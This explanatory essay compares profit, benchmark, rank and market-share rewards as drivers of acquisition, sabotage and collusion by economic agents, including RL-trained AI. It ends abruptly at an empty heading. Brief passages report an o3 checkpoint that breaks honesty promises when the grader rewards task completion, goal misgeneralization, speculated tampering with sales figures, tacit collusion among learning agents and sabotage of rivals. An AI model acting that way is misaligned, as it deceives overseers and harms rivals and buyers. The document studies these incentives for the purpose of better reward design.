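# Relative-Performance and Market-Share Rewards Compared with Absolute Profit as Drivers of Acquisition

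## Four ways to reward an economic agent

People who hand an economic task to an agent have to decide how to score the result. Economists and computer scientists use the word agent for whoever or whatever does the task, which may be a fund manager, a chief executive or a computer program that trades, sets prices or runs a shop. The obvious score is money earned, but many investors judge a fund by whether it beat the stock market, some companies pay bonuses by rank, and others watch their market share more closely than their profit. Although these scores often agree in a good year, they give an agent different reasons to act, especially for acquisition. Acquisition here means gaining control of resources by creating them, taking them from others or buying up those who hold them.

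### One trading year, scored four ways

Suppose an agent and two rival traders each start the year with $100. The agent earns 8%, and its rivals earn 5% and 12%. The market index, a weighted average of the returns on the shares in the market, earns 10%. Has the agent done well?

An absolute-profit reward equals what the agent itself earns, whatever others earn. With π for the agent's profit, the formula is

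R = π

and the agent scores +$8. A decent year.

A benchmark-relative reward is the agent's result minus a reference result. If r is the agent's return and b the return on the reference, then

R = r − b

which comes to 8 − 10 = −2 percentage points. The trades are the same and the year is now a bad one. The reasoning behind the subtraction is that an investor could have bought the index and made 10% without paying anyone to pick shares. *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization with a Financial Goal* (2025) defines a benchmark portfolio along these lines, as a model portfolio that lets investors measure the value an active manager adds. The choice of reference matters a good deal: against the average of its two rivals, 8.5%, the agent is only half a point down. (A close cousin, the relative-profit reward, subtracts some fraction of a rival's profit from the agent's own.)

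A rank-based reward depends only on the agent's place in an ordering of competitors. If k is that place and V(k) the prize that goes with it,

R = V(k)

and here k = 2. What second place is worth depends on the prizes. With a single prize for the winner the agent gets nothing, and with equal prizes for the top two it gets as much as the trader who made 12%. Distances drop out entirely, so the agent would be second with 5.1% or with 11.9%. Economists call a contest with this kind of pay a tournament.

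A market-share reward equals the agent's fraction of a total, which for firms is usually sales or customers and for traders can be wealth. If w is the agent's wealth at the end of the year and W is everybody's,

R = w / W

which gives 108 / 325, or 33.23%. The agent began with 33.33%. It made $8 and lost ground, because its rivals on average grew faster.

### Creating, taking and destroying

The table changes the year one thing at a time. The index stays at 10% except where every return moves together.

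| What happens | Absolute profit | Against the index | Rank | Share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year as described | +$8 | −2 points | 2nd | 33.23% |
| Every return, the index included, is 10 points higher | +$18 | −2 points | 2nd | 33.24% |
| The agent creates another $5 | +$13 | +3 points | 1st | 34.24% |
| The agent takes $5 from the leading rival | +$13 | +3 points | 1st | 34.77% |
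| The agent destroys $5 of the leading rival's money | +$8 | −2 points | 1st | 33.75% |

A rising market more than doubles the absolute-profit reward but leaves the other scores unchanged, except for a difference of about a hundredth of a point in market share. The case for relative rewards is that they don't reward an agent for favorable market conditions it didn't create.

An agent can raise its score through its own actions in three ways: creating value, taking resources from rivals, or reducing what rivals have. Absolute profit gives the same $5 reward for creating $5 as for taking it. Economists long kept this problem out of their models by assuming that property rights are perfectly and costlessly enforced. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) reviews the research that drops this assumption and treats production and "grabbing the product and wealth of others" as competing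 uses of the same resources. When grabbing costs little, an agent that maximizes absolute profit will grab unless the law or the rules of the simulation restrain it. A market-share reward is slightly higher for taking than for creating (34.77% against 34.24%), because newly created money enlarges the total of which the agent holds a fraction.

The rewards differ sharply when the agent destroys some of the leader's wealth. The agent still has its $108 and has acquired nothing, so neither absolute profit nor the comparison with the index rewards the attack. Yet the agent moves up to first place and its share grows by half a point. Even if the attack cost it 50 cents, it would still come first, with $107.50 to the former leader's $107. Economists call this the spite effect, in which an agent gains relative standing through an act that harms it but harms its rivals more. *Convergence in Finite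 Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning* (Vallee and Yildizoglu, 2007) traces the term to evolutionary biology. Employers who use tournaments face the same problem. *Incentives in Tournaments with Endogenous Prize Selection* (Irlenbusch and Harbring) points out that relative-performance pay is meant to encourage productive effort but can also tempt agents to degrade what their competitors produce.

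An agent rewarded on absolute profit can still have reason to harm competitors. Firms that sell to the same customers usually gain when a rival does badly, because some of the rival's buyers switch to them. Such an agent may well commit sabotage if it brings in more than it costs, but only an agent rewarded on rank or share has a reason to go further. A benchmark removes the motive for sabotage only if the agent can't influence the benchmark. If the index is replaced with the average of the two rivals, destroying $5 of the leader's money lifts the agent from −0.5 to +2 points.

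When an agent buys a rival at a fair price, its share of customers jumps that day, but its profit does not change because it has exchanged money for a business of equal worth.

### From reward to behaviour

A program trained by reinforcement learning acts, receives a number as its reward, and is adjusted so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely in similar situations. In *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum* (2026), several service providers simultaneously choose their prices (in another version, their quantities), customers divide among them, and each provider's reward is its own revenue, r = p·x, or price times quantity sold. No provider knows the demand curve. Each has a network that estimates the value of every allowed price, given what all the providers did in the last few rounds, and the training algorithm corrects the estimates as results come in. When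 running costs are zero, revenue equals profit, so this is the simplest form of the absolute-profit reward. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion* (Zai and Berry, 2026) likewise models each firm as a learner that sets its price to maximize its own profit. To train the same firms on market share, a designer would only need to change the line of code that computes the reward.

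Absolute profit is also used as a test score. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* summarizes a simulation, built by Andon Labs, in which an AI agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and deals with adversarial suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money balance at the end, so money the agent keeps by wrongly refusing a refund counts the same as money from an honest sale.

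An agent trained on profit may not end up wanting profit. The reward is an input to the training algorithm, which strengthens anything that reliably went along with reward, and that may or may not be a concern for the reward itself. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which the only reward came from reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right, so when they then put the coin in random places, it generally ignored the coin and ran competently to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) widens the definition of this failure to any kind of machine learning and excludes mere incompetence by requiring that the system still be capable of doing what its designers intended in the new setting.

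In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent moved through a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and only opened chests brought reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so a key was always worth having. In the test, where the proportions were reversed, the agent treated keys as something like an end in themselves. It went out of its way to collect all of them before it opened the last chest, although half were useless, and it sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the corner of the screen.

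Money is also a means, so one can imagine a trading agent, trained on tasks where cash was always short, that keeps accumulating cash when it no longer helps. This is only an analogy with a maze game. But means and ends can also be confused before training, in the reward function itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it. The owner of a fund presumably wants a pension or a hospital wing and has a point of satiation, beyond which more money adds almost nothing, but R = π rewards every extra unit of profit equally.

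Evidence from language models, however, suggests that some systems do come to track the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The researchers further trained copies of each checkpoint on invented documents about what the automated grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership prefers, with the two always in conflict. They then set a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time, so sensitivity to the grader grew during training. The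 researchers limit their claim to the kind of tasks they tested, which were mostly coding, and the checkpoints were not finished products.

A market-share reward could therefore produce an agent that likes winning customers, likes cutting prices, or does whatever it believes the scorer counts as share, perhaps including tampering with the sales figures. These agents may be impossible to tell apart during training. Varying the training helps somewhat. In the coin game, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. The formulas describe how an agent behaves if it maximizes its reward, so whether they hold for a trained agent has to be tested.

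### Two firms in one market

The three traders had no influence on one another's returns unless one of them stole or destroyed. Most competitors do have such influence, simply by selling things. The simplest model of it is the Cournot duopoly, a market in which two firms choose quantities at the same time and the total quantity sets the price. Let the firms make q₁ and q₂ units, and let the margin, meaning the price minus the cost of making one unit, be

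m = 120 − (q₁ + q₂)

so that every additional unit from either firm lowers the margin by 1 for both. Firm 1's profit is its quantity times the margin:

π₁ = q₁ × (120 − q₁ − q₂)

Suppose each firm maximizes its absolute profit and takes the other's quantity as given. When firm 1 makes slightly more, it earns the margin on the extra output and loses a little on everything it was already selling. Its profit peaks where the two effects cancel, at 120 − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0, or

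q₁ = (120 − q₂) / 2

This is firm 1's best response, and firm 2's has the same form with the labels swapped. If firm 2 makes 30 units, firm 1 does best with 45. Firm 2's best response to 45 is 37.5, firm 1's response to that is 41.25, and the quantities converge to 40 each. At those quantities, neither firm can gain by changing its quantity alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The margin is 120 − 80 = 40, and each firm earns 40 × 40 = 1,600. Osborne, in *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*, follows the same steps for a price of 120 minus total quantity and a unit cost of 30, and gets 30 units and a profit of 900 per firm. According to Vallee and Yildizoglu, economists concluded that under standard assumptions this back-and-forth adjustment becomes unstable with three or more firms.

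If the two firms act as one, their joint profit is Q × (120 − Q), where Q is the total quantity. It peaks at Q = 60, where each firm sells 30 units at a margin of 60 and makes a profit of 1,800. At the other extreme, firms that treat the price as fixed keep expanding until a unit sells for only what it costs. Total output is then 120, or 60 each if they split it evenly, and neither makes a profit.

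The last column below gives the buyers' gain, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. With this demand curve, the gain equals half the square of the total quantity.

| Outcome | Units per firm | Margin | Profit per firm | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint monopoly | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Cournot | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Competitive | 60 | 0 | 0 | 7,200 |

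Moving from the Cournot outcome to the joint monopoly earns the firms 400 more between them and costs buyers 1,400. To firms rewarded for absolute profit, this looks like success. But they raise their score by taking 400 from buyers, not rivals, and the other 1,000 that buyers lose is destroyed.

The monopoly outcome is also hard to sustain. If one firm stays at 30 units, the other does best by producing 45, which earns it 2,025 and leaves the first with 1,350. To both stay at 30, the firms must collude, which means coordinating to keep prices above the competitive level, whether by agreement or by learned habit. Habit may be enough, since Zai and Berry cite a growing literature in which agents that learn independently drift into tacit collusion. All of this depends on how much each firm earns. A firm rewarded only for its share of sales would score 50% in every row of the table, whether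 it earned 1,800 or nothing.

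## Why a share of the market is zero-sum and never secure

The two firms' shares add up to 100% whatever they produce, so one firm can gain only what the other loses. Rewards based on share are therefore zero-sum, since a fixed total of 100 creates the same incentives as a total of zero. Two firms rewarded on market share alone have nothing to gain by colluding. Each can still gain by increasing its own sales or damaging its rival's, and which works better depends on how large the firm already is.

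### Adding a unit and removing one

Suppose the agent holds x units of whatever the reward counts, such as sales, customers or money, and its rivals hold y units between them. The agent's share is

s = x / (x + y)

Differentiating with respect to x gives the value of a little more of its own:

∂s/∂x = y / (x + y)²

Removing a little of what the rivals hold is worth

−∂s/∂y = x / (x + y)²

Because the denominators are the same, a firm gains x/y times as much share by removing a rival's unit as by adding one of its own. The table gives the gain in percentage points per unit in a market of 100 units.

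| Units the agent holds, out of 100 | Adding a unit | Removing a rival's unit | Taking a rival's unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

An agent with 90 of the 100 units raises its share nine times as much by removing a rival's unit as by adding one of its own. This ratio comes from derivatives, which are exact only for tiny changes, but whole units give almost the same result. Adding a unit raises the agent's share to 91/101, or 90.10%, while removing a rival's raises it to 90/99, or 90.91%. For an agent with 10 units the ratio is reversed, so growing raises its share far more. Because the trader in the first example held about a third of the money, destroying $5 of the leader's wealth raised the trader's share only about half as much as creating $5 did.

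The dominant agent would even sacrifice some of its own holdings to destroy its rivals'. If it burns 9 of its 90 units to destroy one of its rivals' 10, it holds 81 of the remaining 90, which is still 90%. If it burns fewer than 9, its share rises. This is the spite effect, with the agent giving up as many as nine units for each one its rivals lose.

These figures leave out the cost of each act. Building a unit may be cheap, and a firm that sabotages a competitor risks a lawsuit. But for the agent with 90 units, building is the better use of money only if removal costs more than nine times as much.

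Small firms in a crowded market have little motive to attack each other, partly because bystanders share in the benefit. With ten firms of 10 units each, a firm that destroys one of a competitor's units gains 0.1 percentage points of market share, and so does each of the eight firms that did nothing. The attacker would have gained 0.9 points by adding a unit of its own instead.

### A target that moves

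Doubling everyone's holdings leaves every share where it was:

2x / (2x + 2y) = x / (x + y)

When reward depends on market share, no amount of wealth guarantees a given reward. A firm with a billion dollars whose rivals together have a billion holds a half share, the same as a lemonade stand with one equal competitor.

Growth makes this a practical problem. If the agent's holdings grow at rate h and its rivals' at rate g, its share changes at the rate

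ds/dt = s(1 − s)(h − g)

which is zero only when h = g, unless the agent has everything or nothing. It has to grow as fast as its rivals just to stand still. Suppose it begins level with them at 50% and they grow by 10% a year. If the agent doesn't grow at all, its share is 47.6% after one year and 27.8% after ten. If it grows by 5% a year it has 63% more than it began with after ten years, and its share has still dropped to 38.6%.

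A market-share reward never satiates in the sense that no fixed amount of resources is enough whatever the rivals do. It does not rise without limit as resources accumulate, because a share can't exceed 100%. If the rivals stay at 10 units in total while the agent grows from 90 to 990, its share rises from 90% to 99%, and another 1,000 units add only half a percentage point. A reward linear in profit has no such ceiling, so it is the less modest of the two when rivals stand still.

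The ceiling is only partly reassuring, though, because as an agent nears it, adding a unit raises its share by less and removing a rival's unit raises it by more, as the last row of the table shows. For an agent with 99 of 100 units, adding one unit raises its share by about a hundredth of a percentage point, while removing the rivals' last unit raises it by a full point. Even at 100%, the agent has a reason to keep newcomers out, since any newcomer would lower its reward.

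Shrinking gains stop an agent from spending only if it also has a reason to save its money. The marginal gain in share, y/(x + y)², gets small but stays above zero as long as there is a rival. An agent rewarded only for share therefore has a reason to spend its whole budget, even for the last thousandth of a point. If the reward also subtracts costs, or if the agent has other uses for the money, the agent will stop much earlier.

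### Six rewards compared

A designer who wants a profit reward to satiate can cap it, R = min(π, C), so that profit above C adds nothing. The logarithm, R = ln π for positive profits, reduces the incentive more gradually. Each doubling of profit adds about 0.69 to the reward, whether from $100 to $200 or from $1 million to $2 million. The reward has no ceiling, but the gain from one more dollar is about 1/π, which soon becomes negligible.

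| Reward | Does it satiate? | Is it zero-sum? | Does harming a rival pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear profit | No | No | Only if it brings in money |
| Capped profit | Yes, at the cap | No | Only if it brings in money and the agent is below the cap |
| Logarithmic profit | Gradually, with no ceiling | No | Only if it brings in money, and less as the agent gets richer |
| Relative profit | No | Yes, if two agents each subtract all of the other's profit | Yes, at any level of wealth |
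| Market share | Nearly, if rivals stand still; never, if they keep growing | Yes | Yes, and most for the largest agent |
| Rank | At first place, until somebody threatens it | Yes, if the prizes are fixed | Only if it changes or protects a place |

The entry for relative profit depends on what fraction of the rival's profit each firm subtracts. Subtracting all of the rival's payoff makes any symmetric two-player game zero-sum, as Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) note in *Unbeatable Imitation*. If each firm subtracts only half of its rival's profit, the rewards add up to half of the joint profit, so the firms can again gain together at the expense of buyers. In the Cournot example, each firm would score 900 at the joint monopoly and 800 at the Cournot outcome.

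According to *Cardinal Sins?*, a paper on status and consumption, who would benefit from limiting competition depends on whether status comes from rank or from how far apart people are. People compete wastefully in both cases, but when distances count, the spending that would be best for everyone taken together can leave the rich worse off than unrestricted competition does. By analogy, a dominant firm judged on market share may well oppose a limit on rivalry that would raise the total for everyone, because it benefits most from the rivalry.

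### A contest for a prize of 100

The share formula also appears in the standard model of a fight over a fixed prize, which the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980. He had in mind companies that lobby for a government privilege. Two contestants spend x and y, the money is gone whoever wins, and each contestant's chance of winning is its fraction of the total spending. For a prize of 100, the first contestant's expected profit is

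π = 100 × x / (x + y) − x

A contestant with an absolute-profit reward raises its spending until one more unit brings in only one unit of expected prize:

100 × y / (x + y)² = 1

The left side is the marginal share from above, multiplied by the prize. The contestants are alike, so x = y and the condition becomes 25/x = 1. Each spends 25, wins half the time and earns 50 − 25 = 25 on average. Together they spend 50, which is half of the prize.

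Now reward each contestant for its own profit minus the other's. Extra spending counts twice, because every point it adds to one contestant's chance comes off the other's:

200 × y / (x + y)² = 1

Setting x = y gives spending of 50 each. Each contestant still wins half the time, but together they spend as much as the prize is worth, so on average neither makes a profit.

Contestants rewarded for relative profit don't stop at spending 25 each, because either can get ahead by spending more. If one raises its spending to 50 while the other stays at 25, its chance of winning rises to two thirds and its expected profit falls from 25 to 16.7. The other's expected profit falls further, from 25 to 8.3, which puts the bigger spender 8.3 ahead. Once both spend 50, a contestant that cuts back to 25 earns 8.3 instead of nothing, but its rival earns 16.7. An absolute-profit reward would favour that cut,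 while a relative-profit reward would count it as a loss because it leaves the contestant 8.3 behind.

*Is it really Overdissipation?* (Leininger, 2019) gives the result for any number of contestants. When n contestants compete for a prize V, each spends V × (n − 1)/n² if it maximizes absolute profit, and V/n if it tries to beat the average of the others. With ten contestants and a prize of 100, each spends 9 in the first case and 10 in the second. The choice of reward matters most with two contestants, because in a large field even those maximizing absolute profit together spend nearly the full value of the prize.

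Contestants can also spend more than the prize is worth. In the general version of the model, spending is raised to a power r, so when r is above 1 the bigger spender gets a more than proportional advantage. At r = 1.5, two absolute-profit contestants spend 37.5 each, while two relative-profit contestants spend 75 each, a total of 150 for a prize of 100. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, derived such overspending differently, by looking for spending that is evolutionarily stable, meaning that once everyone has adopted it, nobody who deviates does better than the rest. In a small population this amounts to maximizing relative payoff.

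Leininger thinks the overspending looks irrational only because economists have measured it against the wrong prize. In a contest between two rivals for a prize of 100, a contestant that compares itself with its rival moves 100 ahead by winning and falls 100 behind by losing. Its stake is therefore 200, and it behaves exactly as an absolute-profit contestant would in a contest for 200. With n contestants and a prize of V, the stake is V × n/(n − 1), and contestants never overspend relative to this larger stake. Contestants that care only about absolute profit face the same stake when the losers have to fund the winner's prize, as when a protective tariff moves income from one group to another. Leininger argues that contests in nature are always like this, because an animal that wins food takes it from a finite stock.

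The argument does show that spending 75 can be a sensible response to the stakes, but the 150 is still spent. If the losers pay for the prize, it only changes hands, and all the spending is a loss to the group. If an outsider puts up the prize, as the designer of a simulation might, the group still loses 50, because it spent 150 to win 100.

Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, also questions whether such spending can last. The usual explanation is that contestants imitate whoever did best, but Sano considers this implausible because it can leave them with less than they would get by acting in their own interest. At r = 1.5, each contestant loses 25 on average and could lose nothing by not spending. This is a good objection for people who can leave the contest, but it is weaker for a program whose reward is relative profit. If the program spends nothing while its rival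 spends 75, the rival collects 100 and finishes 25 ahead. If the program also spends 75, it loses 25 on average but stays level. Its reward therefore gives it no reason to quit, though its funds may run out.

### Positional goods

People, like firms, compete for things whose supply can't be expanded. Fred Hirsch called these positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He never defined the term precisely, but Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs a definition from his examples, which include Old Masters, land with access to the sea and leadership jobs. On this reading, positional goods are scarce goods whose supply can be increased little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. They are positional because access to them depends on one's position in something else, usually income or wealth. If two houses come up for sale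 in a sought-after neighbourhood, the two households that can pay most will get them. If every income doubled, the same two households would get them at a higher price.

The economist Robert Frank uses the term differently, for goods whose value depends heavily on comparison. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, offers a choice between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000, and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people, he reports, take the smaller house. But most would rather have four weeks of vacation where others have six than two weeks where others have one, so houses are more positional than vacations. Frank concludes that people work too much and buy too much house, much as rival countries buy too many weapons, because each purchase makes the neighbours' houses look smaller and nobody ends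 up ahead.

He supports this with American housing data. The median new house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase that he says traditional theories predict. He argues that top earners built bigger houses and shifted everyone's idea of an acceptable house, one income level at a time. Cheaper mortgages could also have produced bigger houses, so the growth is weak evidence by itself.

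Market share is positional in both senses, because the total is fixed at 100 percent and each firm's share is measured relative to the others. A firm can therefore reduce its rivals' rewards just by growing, even if it does nothing to attack them. *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (Frank, 2008) gives an everyday example: when some job candidates wear expensive tailored suits, the others become less likely to impress the interviewer, even though their own clothes haven't changed.

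Hirsch's version also matters for absolute-profit rewards because, as Tyssedal stresses, a fixed supply is enough to set off wasteful competition even among people who have no interest in status. A retailer that wants only profit will still bid against its rivals for the one good corner site in town. Rewarding profit instead of market share takes the rivalry out of the reward, but some rivalry remains over inputs the agents can't make more of.

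Evening out the bids does not necessarily help the losers either. Tyssedal imagines ten people competing for three attractive jobs, which go to the best educated. If the gaps in education shrink but the order stays the same, the same three people get the jobs. If everyone has the same education, employers must choose on some other basis, and seven people still miss out. Similarly, a cap on spending in a contest can reduce waste without increasing the number of prizes.

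Critics have objected that Hirsch and Frank take this argument too far. Tyssedal thinks Hirsch's description of positional competition as a zero-sum game is only roughly right, because the supply of many positional goods is only nearly fixed, and a builder can usually fit in a few more houses. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, rejects what he takes to be Hirsch's central claim, that growth merely inflates the prices of scarce positional goods. Hirsch's son Donald makes a similar point about education, which his father had treated as a way of getting ahead of others. In *Note Biografiche*, a set of family recollections and essays, he says that if a broadly educated workforce is more productive, wider education can make everyone better off, even though some of its value still lies in having more of it than other applicants.

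Kashdan and Klein (2006), in *Assume the Positional*, accept that positional scarcity is real but argue against Frank that various mechanisms reduce the waste and that his case for taxing it rests on strong assumptions. Frank himself concedes that there would be no arms race if people cared about comparison equally in every domain, because the loss from falling behind in one would equal the gain from getting ahead in another. Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner (2023), in *Positional preferences and efficiency in a dynamic economy*, work out the conditions under which concern for relative consumption and wealth causes no inefficiency in a growing economy.

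How much this applies to artificial agents depends on what their reward leaves out. People who compare their houses with other people's also want vacations, which limits how far they compete over houses. An agent rewarded only for market share has no other goal to limit how far it competes for share.

### Goals that modest resources can satisfy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes goals that modest resources can satisfy, which he calls resource-satiable, from goals that can always make use of more. Among the six rewards, capped profit is the clearest example of a resource-satiable goal, and linear profit is the clearest counterexample. In 1958, the economist Roy Harrod asked whether growth could ever satisfy a whole society. According to Tyssedal, he distinguished satisfactions that everyone could have from those that only a minority ever could, such as living in the choicest part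 of New York.

An agent whose goal can be fully satisfied may still seek a large amount of resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, starts from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would by default have incentives to amass resources, because resources are useful for almost any goal. Even a harmless goal could then have harmful side effects. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find the argument intuitively compelling but note that the case for it has been mainly philosophical.

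A cap on reward weakens the incentive to acquire more but does not remove it. Suppose an agent's reward is the money it holds at the end of the year, up to $100, and there is a 10% chance of a fire that destroys half its money. With $100, its expected reward is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95. With $200, its reward is 100 whether or not there is a fire. The second $100 therefore adds 5 to the expected reward, purely as insurance, while the first adds 95. Without the cap, each would add 95. The capped agent will not pursue the second $100 if doing so involves any serious cost or risk.

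The example also assumes that the agent can't protect itself with fewer resources, by buying a sprinkler for instance, and that it has no objection to holding more than it needs. An agent has a reason to stay small if its reward falls with every resource it uses, or if it has to leave a forest untouched. But if the danger comes from a competitor rather than a fire, a capped agent may also have a reason to protect itself by weakening the competitor.

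A market-share reward can also have a cap. Suppose share above 30% earns nothing extra. Three firms can then all collect the full reward, with a tenth of the market left over, so the contest between them is no longer zero-sum. If the cap is 60%, two firms can't both reach it, and they are in conflict again. Even a firm that needs only 30% can't settle for a fixed amount of business. If it has 30 units in a market of 100, and the market grows by 10% a year, it will need about 78 units ten years later to collect the same reward.

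## When subtracting a benchmark changes behaviour and when it does not

Subtracting a benchmark, unlike dividing by a market total, can change an agent's score without changing what the agent should do.

Suppose a trader has to choose between a strategy with an expected profit of $8 and one with an expected profit of $6, in a year when the index earns $10 on the same money. Against the index, the strategies score −2 and −4. The first is still better, and by the same $2. More generally, if action a brings profit π(a) and the reference result b does not depend on a, then

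E[π(a) − b] = E[π(a)] − E[b]

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The last term is the same for every action, so it can't change which action is best. The benchmark may swing wildly, and may even rise and fall with the agent's own profit. The result needs only a linear reward, an agent that can't move b, and risk neutrality, meaning that the agent cares about its average reward and not about how much the reward varies. Under these conditions, an agent judged against an index has exactly the same reasons to create, take or buy resources as one with an absolute-profit reward.

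To leave behaviour unchanged, the subtraction also has to apply to every option, including doing nothing. Suppose the trader expects a profit of $8, which the subtraction turns into an expected reward of −2. If it can close its account and collect a reward of zero, it will do so, although it would have stayed in business if rewarded for profit alone.

### Baselines in training

A similar result holds for policy-gradient learning, a family of training methods in which a program chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend on its adjustable parameters. After each action, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction that makes that action more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. If p(a) is the probability of action a, that direction is the gradient ∇ log p(a), and the average update is

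E[R(a) × ∇ log p(a)]

which is also the slope of the expected reward. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward adds −b × E[∇ log p(a)] to the average update. Since ∇ log p(a) = ∇p(a) / p(a),

E[∇ log p(a)] = Σ p(a) × ∇p(a) / p(a) = ∇ Σ p(a) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero and the extra term vanishes. Han and Hu (2026) go through this argument for language models in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The baseline can be random and depend on the prompt, as long as it is independent of the answer for a given prompt.

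Suppose the program picks the better of the two strategies a quarter of the time. In the simplest program, with a single parameter, ∇ log p is 0.75 for the better strategy and −0.25 for the worse. Without a baseline, the updates are 0.75 × 8 = 6 and −0.25 × 6 = −1.5, which average 0.375 when weighted by how often each strategy is picked. With a baseline of 7, they are 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 and −0.25 × (−1) = 0.25, which also average 0.375. But without the baseline, three updates in four push the program towards the worse strategy, and the average is positive only because the fourth is so large. Engineers subtract baselines to reduce this noise.

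Subtracting a baseline changes neither the average update nor which behaviour is best, but it can affect whether training finds that behaviour. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studies a variant called natural policy gradient, which takes larger steps after rare actions. When the baseline is low, nearly every reward exceeds it, so the program becomes more likely to repeat whatever it happened to do. In a test with two actions worth 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs settled on the action worth 0, depending on the step size. The paper also gives a three-action problem in which the least noisy baseline can leave the program stuck on the wrong action, while a noisier baseline leads it to the best one with certainty.

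The cancellation can also fail in practice. Han and Hu point out that the copy of a language model that writes the answers usually differs slightly from the copy in training. Engineers correct for this by weighting each answer by the ratio of the probabilities the two copies assign to it, and they often cap the ratio to keep training stable. With the cap, adding a constant to every reward changes the average update.

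### Group-relative policy optimization

Group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used way to train language models, and its name makes it sound like a contest. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers. A checker scores them, and the algorithm computes for each answer

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

It then makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the group mean replaces a critic, a second network that earlier methods trained to estimate how well the model was doing. Dropping the critic saves a lot of computation.

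GRPO compares a model's runs with each other. Suppose a model runs a simulated shop in eight separate copies of the same simulation and earns $500 on average. GRPO reinforces a run that earned $600 even if another company's model would have made $900. A run can't gain by harming the other seven, because it can't affect them. Subtracting the mean removes the effect of anything the runs share, such as a rich neighbourhood, but the model still learns to earn absolute profit.

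Unlike the mean of the other answers' rewards, the group mean is not strictly independent of the answer, because it includes the answer's own reward. But *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows, as do Han and Hu, that using the full group mean only multiplies each difference by (G − 1)/G, or 7/8 for a group of eight. A slightly larger step size makes up for that.

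Dividing by the standard deviation does change the objective. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model gets a question right with probability p. The standard deviation is then √(p(1 − p)). *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that, with large groups, GRPO optimizes 2 arcsin √p instead of p. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 5% or 95%. An extra percentage point of success therefore counts more than twice as much on a question the model almost always gets right or wrong as on one it gets right half the time.

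*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this as a bias and proposes dropping the division. Davis and Recht are less concerned, because a model flexible enough to answer everything correctly would reach the same optimum either way. The weights can change the optimum for a model that has to trade some questions off against others.

The model often learns nothing from hard questions. If all eight answers are wrong, every difference from the mean is zero. This happens 66% of the time for a question with a 5% success rate. Bay and Yearick estimate that on a set of about 215,000 mathematics problems, 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. In a training experiment in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), the division scaled up rewards about 17% more on hard prompts than on easy ones when there was anything to learn, but an average hard prompt produced a usable update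 on only 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for an easy one.

The groups that do produce updates are also unrepresentative. For the question with a 5% success rate, about 15% of the answers in mixed groups are right, so a right answer looks less rare than it is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this kind of error without removing it.

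When the reward is money, the division removes differences in the size of the stakes. Suppose a trading model is trained in four markets, and in each market half of its runs share a habit, such as buying more of whatever has just fallen in price. Runs with the habit earn $2 more than the others in each of three small markets, and $1,000 less in one large market. If nothing else differs between the runs, subtracting the mean gives the habit a score of +1 in each small market and −500 in the large one, so training weakens it. After the division, the scores are +1 in each small market and −1 in the large one. If the habit is equally easy to learn or unlearn in each market, training now strengthens it, although it reduces earnings by a total of $994 across the four markets.

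### A bonus without a penalty

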